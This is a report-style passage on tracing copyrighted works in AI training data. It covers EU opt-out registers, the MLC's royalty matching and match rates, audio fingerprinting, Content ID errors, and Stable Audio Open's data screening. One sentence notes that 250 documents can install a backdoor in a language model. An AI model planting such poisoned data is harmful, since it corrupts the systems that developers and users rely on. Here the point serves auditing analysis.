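Registers of rights reservations deal with AI training directly. Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to do so. Owners can reserve this right for online works with a machine-readable notice. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, usually called opt-outs.

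Many website owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. It protects a web address rather than a work, which is a serious weakness for music. Senftleben gives the example of SACEM, which has opted out on behalf of its members through a notice on its own website. Copies of their songs are on thousands of other sites, and a crawler that finds one will not detect the notice unless the other site repeats it.

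A register can instead attach the refusal to the work itself. Spawning, a company co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, started an early one for images. In 2022 it opened a search tool called Have I Been Trained?, where artists could look for their pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of image links, and flag those they wanted developers to leave out. Stability AI agreed to honour these requests when it trained the next version of its image generator, but other developers were not obliged to consult the register.

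SoundExchange, the American society that collects web-radio fees for recordings, announced a register for music in September 2024 and expected to launch it early the following year. Labels and other owners would list the recordings they did not want AI developers to use, and developers could check the list before adding recordings to a training set. SoundExchange (2024) planned to build the register on its database of ISRCs, which covered more than 126 million recordings. Owners and developers would take part voluntarily, and owners would keep all their rights whether or not they listed their recordings.

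ISRCs make the list precise, but a file copied from the web may have lost its ISRC, and the developer must then recognise the recording by some other means. The register also covers only recordings. If Ana's label refuses permission for the studio version of the song, the label's entry does not show whether Ana, Ben and Chloe have reserved their rights in the work, or what the other label has decided about the cover.

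### The planned European register

The European Union is considering a register for every kind of work. The European Commission (2025) commissioned a feasibility study with an estimated budget of €300,000 and published the results in July 2026. The study found a register technically feasible and recommended a pilot. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the pilot would test a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

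The register would recognise works by fingerprint, so a file would not need to carry a code or a notice. The study chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which anyone can compute from a file with free software. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes its five parts:

- a meta-code, made from the title and other descriptive information where available;
- a semantic-code, for finding content with a similar meaning;
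- a content-code, which is the fingerprint of the text, image, sound or video itself;
- a data-code, computed from the raw bytes of the file;
- an instance-code, for checking that a file is unaltered.

To opt out, an owner computes the ISCC of the work, creates a record in the register and adds the refusal. A developer that has obtained a file computes its ISCC and sends it to the register, which returns any refusal attached to a match. The code is computed from the content, so a copy should still match after it is renamed, converted to another format, compressed, cropped or slightly edited. An owner can later change the preference by updating the record, and the change then applies to every copy.

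The developer needs a copy of the file to compute the code, so the study describes a separate check that lets a crawler skip whole websites whose owners have opted out.

This design is awkward for songs, because a fingerprint of the sound identifies a recording rather than the song itself. The study, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, says that fingerprinting allows "work-level identification". But the code for Ana's studio version, which should match a compressed copy, probably wouldn't match the cover, which has different voices and instruments. To protect every version of the song, the songwriters would need somebody to fingerprint each recording and link it to the ISWC. The register could store such industry codes alongside the ISCC, but the links would have to come from the same incomplete databases that the GRD was meant to replace.

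The register would not decide who owns a work either. Someone could opt out a work they don't own, or co-owners could disagree about whether to allow training. The study covers procedures for disputes, but the outcome would still depend on contracts outside the register.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission in October, supports an EU register because developers have no agreed standard to follow. The publishers' association STM objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies comply. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* criticises the alternative of having owners embed opt-outs in individual files. It argues that people can alter this information, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it does not reliably show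 who owns the work. A fingerprint register would largely avoid the problems of alteration and removal, but it would still not reliably show ownership.

The European Commission has not decided whether to build the register. The British government considered a "do not train" register as part of a copyright reform but shelved the plan after respondents to its consultation warned that opting out would heavily burden individual creators and small businesses.

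### Turning refusals into better rights data

Senftleben wants to use opt-outs to repair ownership records. An owner who hopes a developer will ask for a licence has good reason to add a name, contact details, the countries covered and a description of the repertoire to the opt-out, whereas a bare refusal needs no information about the work. SACEM's notice, for example, could link to a database of the songs it covers.

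Owners already send similar information to platforms such as YouTube so that the platforms will block unauthorised uploads. Senftleben proposes that the law require owners to also send both kinds of notice, in a standard format, to a central European repository, possibly hosted by the EUIPO. Owners would then keep the records up to date while protecting or selling their rights.

This is a promising answer to the GRD's problem because it gives owners their own reason to supply good data. But the register would be incomplete, since an owner who neither objects to training nor wants to sell a licence would have no reason to submit anything. Senftleben also points out that blocking notices concern the right to make a work available to the public, while training involves the right to copy it, and different companies may hold these rights. The notices may also include little information about the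 work's content, which a developer choosing training material would want to know.

### Why a refusal is not evidence of training

Even a complete list of refusals would not show what a developer had trained on. Suppose Ana's label opts out the studio recording in 2026. A developer might have trained on it in 2023, found it in 2027 and removed it, ignored the refusal, or never come across it. The register entry would look the same in every case. A missing entry also doesn't show whether a work was used, or even whether its owner refused, since the owner may have opted out in some other way. The Berne Convention limits how far the European Union can make copyright depend on registration, and the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes the register only as a "complementary means" of opting out.

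A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how hard it is to prove that a model was trained on particular works. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training on press articles infringed copyright. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. The opinion does not bind the court. An entry in an opt-out register could have proved that the publisher refused permission, but not that Google trained Gemini on the articles.

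Developers' checks against such a register could be more informative than the register itself. A developer that computed an ISCC for every file it obtained, and kept the codes with the date and result of each check, would have a list of what it had collected. The date would matter because owners can change their preferences later. If the developer also marked which files remained after filtering and which training run used them, an auditor could search the list for a known work without receiving the dataset.

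## How the US mechanical licensing body matches uses to works

Streaming services know which recordings people played each month, but often not which songs those recordings contain. In the United States, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) matches the recordings to songs and publishes detailed figures on how much it identifies. Those figures give some idea of how well anyone could turn a developer's list of files into a list of works.

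### The licence and the monthly reports

A service that streams a song on demand owes the songwriters and publishers a mechanical royalty, which is a payment for copying the work. Until 2021 the services had to find the owners themselves, and unpaid royalties accumulated for songs they could not match to an owner. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 introduced a compulsory blanket licence for streaming and download services, and the Copyright Office chose the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) in 2019 to run it. According to the MLC's *Annual Report 2025*, 63 services held the licence in March 2026 and reported $943.5 million in royalties for music played in 2025.

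Each service must send a usage report every month. The report is due within 15 days of the end of the month if the service wants an invoice, and otherwise within 45 days, when payment is also due. The MLC then has 30 days to pay the owners. According to an MLC announcement carried by Radio Facts, the reports list recordings and generally include the name of the distributor that delivered each recording to the service, along with any other details the distributor supplied. The MLC therefore starts with descriptions written by someone outside the service, including any mistakes they contain.

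When publishers license songs directly to a service, the service still reports the use of those songs, and the MLC matches it and subtracts the amount from the service's bill. For 2025, the MLC attributed $29.4 million of use to such deals. AI companies' direct deals do not produce a comparable record.

A service that fails to report or pay can lose its licence. In 2025 the MLC sent default notices to 13 services, and 11 of them fixed the problem. It terminated the licences of the other two, Napster and Music Health. Napster had not paid its royalties, and Music Health had not sent its usage reports or paid its share of the MLC's costs.

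### From a recording to a song

If a service reports streams of the studio recording of Ana, Ben and Chloe's song, search software first compares the reported details with the works in the MLC's database. Not everyone who depends on the result knows how closely the details must match. A rights owner complained in a post on The Trichordist, an advocacy blog, that the MLC had left titles unmatched even when it had the song title, the writers and the ISRC.

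If the software finds no match, a team of more than 30 people may try to match the recording manually. They look for missing details in other societies' databases, credit listings and the streaming services' websites. They treat none of these sources as authoritative and compare several where necessary. Selected colleagues then check the matches.

Five outside companies help the MLC with matching. In a December 2025 letter to the Copyright Office, the MLC (2025) said that these companies make and check matches independently and find other versions of the same recording across services. They also identify non-musical content so that the MLC can remove it from the royalty pool.

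The MLC lists the remaining unmatched recordings in a searchable tool, where songwriters and publishers can propose matches for its staff to verify. Every month it emails its members a list of the 3,000 unmatched recordings worth the most money. By the end of 2025 it had given independent distributors data on more than 6.6 million unmatched recordings, hoping they would alert the musicians.

A match does not guarantee that every owner gets paid. If Chloe has never claimed her fifth of the song, the MLC can pay Ana's and Ben's publishers but has to hold Chloe's money. It accepts ownership data only from owners and their agents, so its staff cannot enter a claim for Chloe even if they find her name in the album credits. They can try to contact her, though. In 2025 such outreach brought in more than 220 new payees, who received over $3.9 million.

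Every month, the MLC compares unmatched recordings with the latest version of its database, a step it calls reprocessing. If Ana's publisher registers the song two years late, the MLC can still match plays from before then. For music played in 2021, unmatched royalties fell from $91.8 million in March 2022 to $40.8 million four years later. Unclaimed royalties fell more slowly, from $59.8 million to $39.5 million.

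Keeping the old reports also lets the MLC correct its own mistakes. According to the MLC's *June 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026), its system had wrongly divided some payments from Spotify and Apple among each service's plans, so some members received too much and others too little. The MLC began recalculating them, starting with Apple's from 2021.

### How much the MLC identifies

The MLC measures its match rate in royalties and counts unclaimed shares as matched. The distribution rate leaves out unclaimed and held money, so it is always lower.

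| Year of use | Match rate at first | Match rate by March 2026 | Distribution rate at first | Distribution rate by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| 2022 | 84.9% | 93.4% | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| 2023 | 85.3% | 92.9% | 74.9% | 86.3% |
| 2024 | 84.3% | 91.4% | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| 2025 | 84.5% | 88.6% | 75.9% | 80.9% |

The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* gives slightly higher rates for 2025, 85 per cent initially and 90 per cent later. It covers the twelve payments the MLC made that year, mostly for music played between October 2024 and September 2025.

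The initial match rate has barely moved in five years, even though the database keeps growing. Hollabaugh (2026) reports in *U.S. Register Of Copyrights Continues Designation Of The MLC* that members registered more than 8 million songs in 2025 and that the total had passed 54 million by June 2026. New recordings probably arrive about as fast as the registrations needed to identify them. The MLC's *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) puts the latest initial rate at nearly 83 per cent and the overall rate, after reprocessing, at over 92 per cent. Anyone looking up a recently played recording would therefore be less likely to find a match than the overall rate suggests.

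In February 2026 the MLC was still holding $614.9 million from the licence:

- $328.2 million was unmatched, because the MLC had not linked the recording to a registered song.
- $260.5 million was unclaimed, because it had identified the song but nobody had claimed all the shares.
- $26.2 million was on hold, for reasons such as ownership disputes, excess claims and legal proceedings.

The backlog has grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of the royalties the MLC has processed. The MLC's *2024 Annual Royalty Recap* puts the backlog at $519.8 million at the end of 2024, with the unmatched part equal to 8.4 per cent of all royalties processed. By February 2026 that share had fallen to 7.8 per cent. The law requires any money left over to be divided eventually among the owners of songs that did earn royalties, and the MLC's *Market Share Distributions* gives April 2027 as the planned start.

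For an auditor who wants to know which works a dataset contains, only the unmatched money counts as a failure. Chloe's missing claim leaves the song's ownership information incomplete, but the MLC has still identified the song.

### Measuring by money or by recording

A match rate measured in money overstates the share of recordings the MLC matches. In a hypothetical month with 1,000 recordings, 100 hits earn 90 per cent of the royalties, and the MLC matches all of them. The other 900 share the remaining 10 per cent equally, and it matches half of them. The MLC has therefore matched 95 per cent of the royalties but only 55 per cent of the recordings.

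If *r* is what a recording earns and *m* is 1 for a matched recording and 0 for an unmatched one, there are two ways to calculate the rate:

- **By value:** the sum of *m* × *r*, divided by the sum of *r*. This gives 90 + 5 = 95 per cent.
- **By recording:** the sum of *m*, divided by the number of recordings. This gives (100 + 450) / 1,000 = 55 per cent.

The match rate by value is higher than the rate by number of recordings whenever matched recordings earn more, on average, than unmatched ones. This is very likely true of the MLC's data, because popular songs tend to have professional publishers who register them, and the monthly list of 3,000 recordings directs members to the most valuable gaps. The published rates are all based on money, so they do not show how large the difference is.

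Measuring the match rate by value suits an organisation that pays people, but it would be a poor measure for a training record. The 250 documents that can install a backdoor in a language model would earn nothing, and neither would most web pages. A developer could identify nearly everything of commercial value in its dataset and still not know what half the files were. An auditor would need the rate by item, and ideally also by quantity of text or audio, since a few long works can make up much of a dataset.

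Neither rate shows whether the matches are correct. Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026) describes a study by AIMi Labs of 111 tracks on ten of the best-selling albums ever made. All the tracks were registered, and owners had claimed an average of 99.3 per cent of the shares. But the MLC's data linked 56 of the tracks to more than one song. Some of those links may be legitimate, because remixes and adaptations can be registered separately. Others are plainly wrong. Fleetwood Mac's "Don't Stop", for instance, had links to Queen's "Don't Stop Me Now" and Journey's "Don't Stop Believin'" as well as to the right song.

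AIMi Labs is about to launch a catalogue-checking service, so it has an interest in finding errors. Its sample of famous albums is too small and unusual to give an error rate for the whole database, and the public data does not show whether anyone received the wrong payment. Still, the examples are easy to check, and a wrong match counts towards the match rate just as a correct one does. The same mistake in a training record could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a developer had used a song.

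### The money from before 2021

The services also had unmatched royalties left over from 2007 to 2020. The 2018 law limited their liability for past use if they first made "good-faith, commercially reasonable efforts" to find the owners themselves and then handed this money to the MLC. In February 2021, 20 services transferred $424.4 million, along with the related usage reports (Cantrell, 2021, *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs*). The total later rose to about $427 million from 21 services, then fell to $397.3 million when the Copyright Royalty Board finalized the royalty rates for 2018 to 2020.

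By November 2025 the MLC had matched nearly $317 million of this to songs, about four fifths, but had paid out only $228 million. By June 2026 it had paid out $236.6 million, or 59.6 per cent of the total. Progress is now slow, with reprocessing releasing $615,000 in July 2026. At that pace, paying out the remaining $160 million or so would take more than twenty years.

Even so, the MLC identified most of what some of the world's largest technology companies had not. It had advantages they lacked, including a database where owners were registering songs to get paid. It also depended on the old usage reports, because it could not have matched the money to works without a list of recordings. Similarly, if a developer logs each file's details when acquiring it, somebody may be able to identify the works years later, even if nobody can at the time.

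### Why the scheme works, and what its reports lack

The voluntary Global Repertoire Database collapsed over who should pay for it, but US law requires streaming services to pay for the MLC. They pay an annual charge on top of royalties, and the MLC deducts nothing from what owners receive. The 2025 charge was $40.2 million, about 4 per cent of the royalties the services reported. DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from the services' trade association, puts their total investment in the MLC at a quarter of a billion dollars.

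As well as matching, the MLC's funding covers collecting and distributing royalties, answering members' questions and chasing late reports. Matching would be much harder without these other activities. Owners have a reason to register their songs because they could be paid, and services have a reason to report because they could otherwise lose the licence.

Anyone can search the MLC's database for free to see who claims each song and which recordings the MLC has linked to it. A complete copy, which includes the unmatched recordings, costs $100 for the first month and $25 a month after that. More than 400 organisations and individuals subscribed at the end of 2025. This access let AIMi Labs check the links without the MLC's permission, and it goes far beyond what the European rules on repertoire data require. The Copyright Office still wants more disclosure about match rates, according to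 Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*.

Like the European societies, the MLC can pay songwriters without knowing where a service got a file or whether the service edited it. A training record would need those details and a code computed from each file, so that an auditor could check that an entry described the right recording.

The descriptions that the MLC relies on may also be missing from AI training data. A streaming service receives a recording from a distributor, usually with a title and an artist's name, and the MLC still fails to match about a sixth of the royalties to works at the first attempt. A developer that copied the same recording from a website might have only an audio file with a meaningless name, and would have to identify the music from its sound.

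## Fingerprinting of audio and images

Software can often recognise a recording from its sound alone, even if the file has lost its title and ISRC. It computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the content, and looks for a match among the fingerprints of reference files, copies that owners have supplied along with their details. YouTube has relied on this technology for almost twenty years, and a few AI developers have used it to check training data.

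### From spectral peaks to a match

Shazam, founded in 2000, built a service that names a song from a few seconds of sound picked up by a phone. Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes how the company makes its fingerprints:

1. The software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.
2. It keeps only the peaks, which are points with more energy than everything around them, and discards their loudness. What remains is a scatter of dots that looks like a star map.
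3. It pairs each dot with several others nearby. Each pair gives one number, called a hash, that combines the two frequencies and the time between them.
4. It stores every hash in a database, with the identity of the track and the time at which the pair occurs.

To identify a clip, the software computes its hashes in the same way and looks each one up. Some will appear in unrelated tracks by chance, so the software also checks the timing. Suppose a clip starts 62 seconds into the studio recording of Ana, Ben and Chloe's song. A hash 3 seconds into the clip then appears 65 seconds into the track, and a hash at 5 seconds appears at 67. The difference is 62 seconds for each of these matches, whereas it varies among chance matches. A track's score is the number of matching hashes that share the same difference.

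Searching for pairs of peaks is much faster than searching for single peaks. A single peak's frequency, recorded in 10 bits, has only about a thousand possible values, so each one would occur in a huge number of tracks. A pair is recorded as two frequencies and the time gap between them, which takes 30 bits and allows about a billion values. With ten pairs per peak, the database needs about ten times the space, but Wang estimates that the search is about 10,000 times faster.

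The drawback is that a hash survives only if both of its peaks do. If noise leaves each peak a 30 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that both peaks in a given pair survive is 9 per cent. But each peak belongs to several pairs. If *p* is the chance that a peak survives and *F* is the number of pairs it belongs to, the chance that a peak yields at least one usable hash is *p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*F*]. With *p* at 0.3 and *F* at 10, that comes to 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent chance that a single peak survives.

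Wang tested the method on excerpts from a database of 10,000 popular tracks, mixed with noise recorded in a pub. It recognised half of the 15-second excerpts even when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music. For 5-second excerpts, it reached that rate only when the noise was no more than about twice as powerful. A 15-second clip can match even if only 1 or 2 per cent of its hashes survive.

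Wang sets the minimum score for a match by looking at the scores that wrong tracks get and picking a tolerable rate of false alarms, such as 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. A higher minimum produces fewer false alarms but misses more damaged copies.

### Altered copies and covers

Most commercial fingerprints survive compression, background noise, equalisation and moderate changes of speed or pitch, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission. Pitch changes are particularly difficult for methods like Shazam's because they move every peak to a new frequency, which alters every hash. *A Scalable Audio Fingerprint Method with Robustness to Pitch-Shifting* (Fenet, Richard and Grenier, 2011) proposed a fingerprint designed to handle such changes.

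YouTube lists altering pitch among the tricks that uploaders use to avoid detection. Newer systems use neural networks trained on deliberately distorted copies, but Serra and colleagues found none that covered the full range of common distortions.

A cover is harder to match than a distorted copy. Wang did not expect the method to recognise live performances, and the method can distinguish two performances that sound the same to a listener. That precision helps to find the right ISRC, but it does not help a songwriter find other versions of a song. If a singer on another label records Ana's song in a different key and at a different speed, hardly any of the peak pairs will match.

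Finding covers therefore means comparing melodies, which stay recognisable when the key and the instruments change. YouTube uses a tool called Melody ID for this when it finds no matching recording. The fingerprinting company Audible Magic has one called Version ID, according to Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*. A developer that screens its files only for known recordings could miss thousands of covers of songs whose writers have refused permission.

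### Perceptual hashes for images

An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does. One simple version shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives eight bits per row and 64 in all.

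The software compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their fingerprints. A resized or recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while two unrelated images would typically differ in about 32. This version fails to match copies that have been mirrored or heavily cropped. It may also fail to match a second photograph of the same scene, just as an audio fingerprint does not match a cover to the original recording.

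The threshold matters even more when collections are large. Suppose the software accepts up to 10 differing bits. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, about one pair of unrelated images in 100 million would match by accident. Comparing five billion images with a list of a million known ones involves five quadrillion pairs and would produce about 50 million accidental matches.

Searches on that scale need longer codes or stricter thresholds. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to find known child abuse images, represents each image as 144 numbers instead of 64 bits.

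### Content ID's claims and disputes

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007. The system compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' reference files. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf and follows the owner's standing instruction to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its audience.

YouTube's Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, up 14 per cent on the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system that year, and they took the advertising revenue in more than 90 per cent of cases. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders over $12 billion through Content ID. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51 per cent, and won about two thirds of the disputes.

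Uploaders may leave incorrect claims undisputed, so the low dispute rate does not mean that 99.5 per cent of the claims were correct. Someone who earns nothing from a holiday video loses little if a record label puts advertisements on it. An uploader who keeps disputing a claim also risks losing the video and getting a copyright strike against the channel. The dispute rate also excludes copies that Content ID misses.

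The uploaders' success rate is not an error rate either, because an uploader also wins if the owner doesn't answer the dispute within 30 days. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a small earlier study of 29 claims in which owners conceded eight disputes and let the other 21 lapse. Some owners may have stayed silent because they knew they were wrong, and others because the money wasn't worth the effort.

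YouTube warns that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied footage that included NASA's public-domain pictures of a Mars rover. This led to Content ID claims against other channels that had used the same pictures, including NASA's own channel.

### An experiment with known recordings

Arnórsson and colleagues measured the errors directly. They first established the copyright status of the music, then uploaded it as private videos with blank screens and recorded who claimed each video, for which right and in which countries. Their paper, a preliminary draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, reports three main tests.

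| Music uploaded | Correct response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 thirty-second excerpts from protected commercial recordings | Claim all of them | Claimed 54.7% |
| 790 freely licensed recordings of classical works that are out of copyright | Claim none of them | Claimed 45.4% |
| Recordings of 630 later classical works, all still protected in the EU | Apply claims in the US only if the work is still protected there | 62.0% of claims on works protected in the US applied there, as did 49.1% of claims on unprotected works |

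When Content ID claimed one of the 4,000 commercial excerpts, it identified the right work 97.9 per cent of the time. In earlier tests by Google engineers, similar technology recognised at least 90 per cent of the recordings in its database, even from short or degraded samples. Poor matching therefore cannot explain why Content ID left almost half of the excerpts unclaimed.

More likely, many recordings were not in the database, or their owners chose not to claim them. Content ID claimed about 90 per cent of the recordings from the three major label groups but about 51 per cent of the rest. Among recordings from independent labels, it was much more likely to claim popular tracks than obscure ones. The researchers could not see the reference files, so they could not tell whether an unclaimed recording was missing from the database or its owner had chosen not to claim it.

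Coverage of this kind would skew a check of training data. A developer that compared its files with a similar database would identify most of the major labels' music in them but far less of the rest, so its dataset could look more dependent on the major labels than it was.

In the test with freely licensed classical music, 92.6 per cent of the claims named the right composition, but every one of them matched the wrong recording. For instance, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might match a 2010 recording by another artist. Like the wrong links in the MLC's data, such matches would put the wrong titles in a training record.

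The experiment measures what the dispute figures leave out, including works that Content ID should have claimed and didn't. Its results do not give an error rate for YouTube as a whole. The researchers chose music that would test the system, such as freely licensed string quartets, which most uploaders do not post. Many of the recordings were also uploaded in 2023, and coverage may have changed since.

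### False owners

A fingerprint identifies content, but the name of the owner comes from whoever supplied the reference file or registered the rights. YouTube monitors reference files for problems but says it is not in a position to decide who owns a copyright.

In the test with out-of-copyright classical music, the claimant LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims. Some of these claims were based on false information about the composer. One, for example, attributed a piece by Haydn to Béla Bartók. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false assertions of copyright, although the uploads alone cannot show whether anyone entered the wrong names deliberately.

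A criminal case in Arizona established that two men who ran a company called MediaMuv had deliberately and falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs, many by Latin American musicians. They used an intermediary with access to Content ID to collect more than $23 million in other people's royalties before US prosecutors charged them in 2021. Both pleaded guilty and received prison sentences.

For the fraud to work, Content ID had to recognise the songs correctly and direct the money to the false owners. An auditor could still use such matches to identify the recordings in a dataset, but a developer who used them to identify rights holders could pay the wrong person or respect the wrong person's refusal. YouTube restricts access to Content ID partly to prevent abuse, which leaves many small labels dependent on intermediaries.

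### Screening a training set

The best-documented use of fingerprinting on training data comes from Stability AI's work on Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sound effects and short pieces of music. The company wanted to train it only on recordings with Creative Commons licences, which allow free use on stated conditions, and took these from the websites Freesound and the Free Music Archive. But anyone can upload a recording that contains someone else's music, such as a street recording with a hit song in the background, and put a free licence on it.

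*Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes how the developers checked Freesound recordings for copyrighted music. They first used a classifier to find recordings with at least 30 seconds of probable music. The classifier scored recordings from 0 to 1, and the developers set the cut-off at 0.15, low enough to catch all the known music they tested. They then sent the selected recordings to a content-detection company, which Stability AI's *Stable Audio Open 1.0* identifies as Audible Magic, and removed those it flagged. Most of the flagged recordings were field recordings with copyrighted music in the background.

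The developers compared descriptions of the Free Music Archive tracks, such as titles and artists, with a large list of tracks on Spotify, and people reviewed the possible matches. The developers did not report fingerprinting these tracks, so a copyrighted song with a false title and artist could have gone undetected.

After the checks, 472,618 recordings from Freesound and 13,874 from the Free Music Archive remained. Neither the paper nor the model's documentation gives the number of files that Audible Magic checked or the number that the developers removed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell what share of the checked files were a problem or estimate how much the check might have missed.

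The checks had other gaps. The Free Music Archive supplied only 3 per cent of the recordings but 13 per cent of the hours of audio, and its recordings had the weaker check. A Freesound file with 20 seconds of a hit song would not have gone to Audible Magic. The developers' classifier also had to detect the music before Audible Magic could identify it, and faint music may be difficult to detect.

Stability AI published an attribution list that covers every recording it used to train the model. An auditor can look up a particular Freesound recording, or repeat the check with another company's database. The list is much closer to a training record than anything the European form requires. Stability AI's *stable-audio-3-medium* shows that the company reused the Freesound recordings for Stable Audio 3, so the list covers part of that model's data too.

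### Base rates and unregistered works

Even an accurate matching system can produce many false alarms if few of the files are in its database. Suppose a developer checks a million clips, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, contain registered works. The system detects 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other clips. It correctly flags 9,500 clips and wrongly flags 990, so about 91 per cent of its flags are correct. It misses 500 clips that contain registered works.

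The fraction of flags that are correct is *s* × *d* / [*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*], where *s* is the share of clips that contain registered works, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This fraction depends heavily on *s*, as the same system's results on other collections of a million clips show.

| Clips with registered works | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
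|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

A developer that removes every flagged file may not mind losing a thousand wrongly flagged clips. False matches matter more if the developer has to pay for each match, or if an auditor uses the matches as evidence of what the dataset contains. In those cases, someone has to listen to the flagged clips or run a second, independent test on them.

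The calculation leaves out works that nobody has registered. Suppose that another 200,000 of the million clips are copyrighted recordings by musicians who never supplied a reference file. The system will report no match for nearly all of them, as it would for birdsong. Although it has found 95 per cent of the registered works, it has found less than 5 per cent of all the copyrighted ones.

Serra and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is general, because a search may find no match when the matching failed, the database was incomplete or the recording was new. "No matches found" is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of copyrighted music, especially if the music comes from independent artists. A correct match also does not prove that a developer lacked permission, since an owner may have licensed the recording directly.

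### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

Hash matching also helped to uncover the child abuse images linked from LAION-5B. Thiel's 2023 study at Stanford searched only part of the dataset, starting with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated as very likely to be unsafe, where matches were far more frequent. Thiel submitted the links to PhotoDNA, so the researchers did not need to view or keep the images, and then looked for other images that resembled the matches.

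The study's count of 3,226 suspected entries was probably too low. Lists of known abuse images are incomplete, the classifier may have missed some images, and others were no longer online at the time of the search. An abuse image that no authority has seen has no hash on any list, just as an unregistered song has no reference file.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation. This total is lower than Thiel's because it includes only matches with those lists, while Thiel's also included suspected images found by other methods. The cleaning could not change models already trained on the original dataset.

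In this case, a match was enough to settle the safety question because the people who compiled the lists had already judged what the images showed, whereas a music database contains no such judgement.

### Searching a dataset for a known work

An outsider can run these checks only with access to the files or a usable list of them. LAION-5B was public, but many datasets are not. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed recent research papers on audio models and found that the models' developers had not released 61 of the 77 proprietary datasets they used. Water & Music describes a plan by the music-data company BMAT to certify training sets by scanning them against its fingerprints, but this would also need the developer's cooperation.

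A developer that keeps a list of codes from its checks against an opt-out register, with notes on filtering and training, could add audio fingerprints to that list. An auditor, or Ana herself, could then submit a recording as a membership query. This works even if the song is unregistered, because Ana supplies the copy to search for. Serra and colleagues describe a similar system for AI-generated audio, in which the company running a generator keeps fingerprints of everything the generator produces.

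Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Wang stores 64 bits for each pair of peaks. At ten peaks a second and ten pairs per peak, the fingerprints for Stable Audio Open's 7,300 hours of recordings would take up about 21 gigabytes, compared with about 4.6 terabytes for the same audio in uncompressed CD quality.

The developer would need to compute the fingerprints before editing the files. Stability AI cut its recordings into chunks of about five seconds to train one part of Stable Audio Open, and short clips are harder to recognise. Covers would still require a melody search, and books and articles need methods that compare passages of text. The auditor would also have to trust that the developer had fingerprinted everything, since a search would give the same result for a file left out of the database as for one the developer never had.

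## Identifying books and articles in text licensing

Collecting societies for books and journals developed around photocopying. An ordinary photocopier keeps no record of what it copies, unlike a streaming service, which logs every play. Many of these societies have therefore never had a full list of what their licensees copied, and they estimate it from surveys.

### Dividing the money by survey

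In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency sells blanket licences to universities, schools, companies and government departments. It distributed £91.5 million in 2023–24, according to its submission to Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The agency writes that it cannot take account of who owns each extract people copy, so it shares the fees among "all the relevant rightsholders". Its American counterpart, the Copyright Clearance Center, opened in 1978. The center's chief executive, Armstrong (2025), said in *Keynote Address* that it offers only voluntary collective licences and that designing a new one takes a year or more. Both bodies now also license some uses in AI systems.

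The CLA asks a selection of universities to record their copying for a few weeks so it can decide who receives the licence fees. The licence obliges universities to cooperate. The University of St Andrews' *Copyright Licencing Agency* describes an exercise that ran from 19 January to 6 March 2026. Staff had to fill in an online form each time they scanned, copied or printed copyrighted material, but students did not have to take part. The University of York's *CLA data collection exercise* (2024) describes one in which staff could also report their copying with a button on campus printers.

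The survey provides only part of the CLA's data. The University of Bath tells its staff that its library separately reports the extracts it scans for online courses. The licence therefore produces an itemised record of these scans and a sample of the copying covered by the survey.

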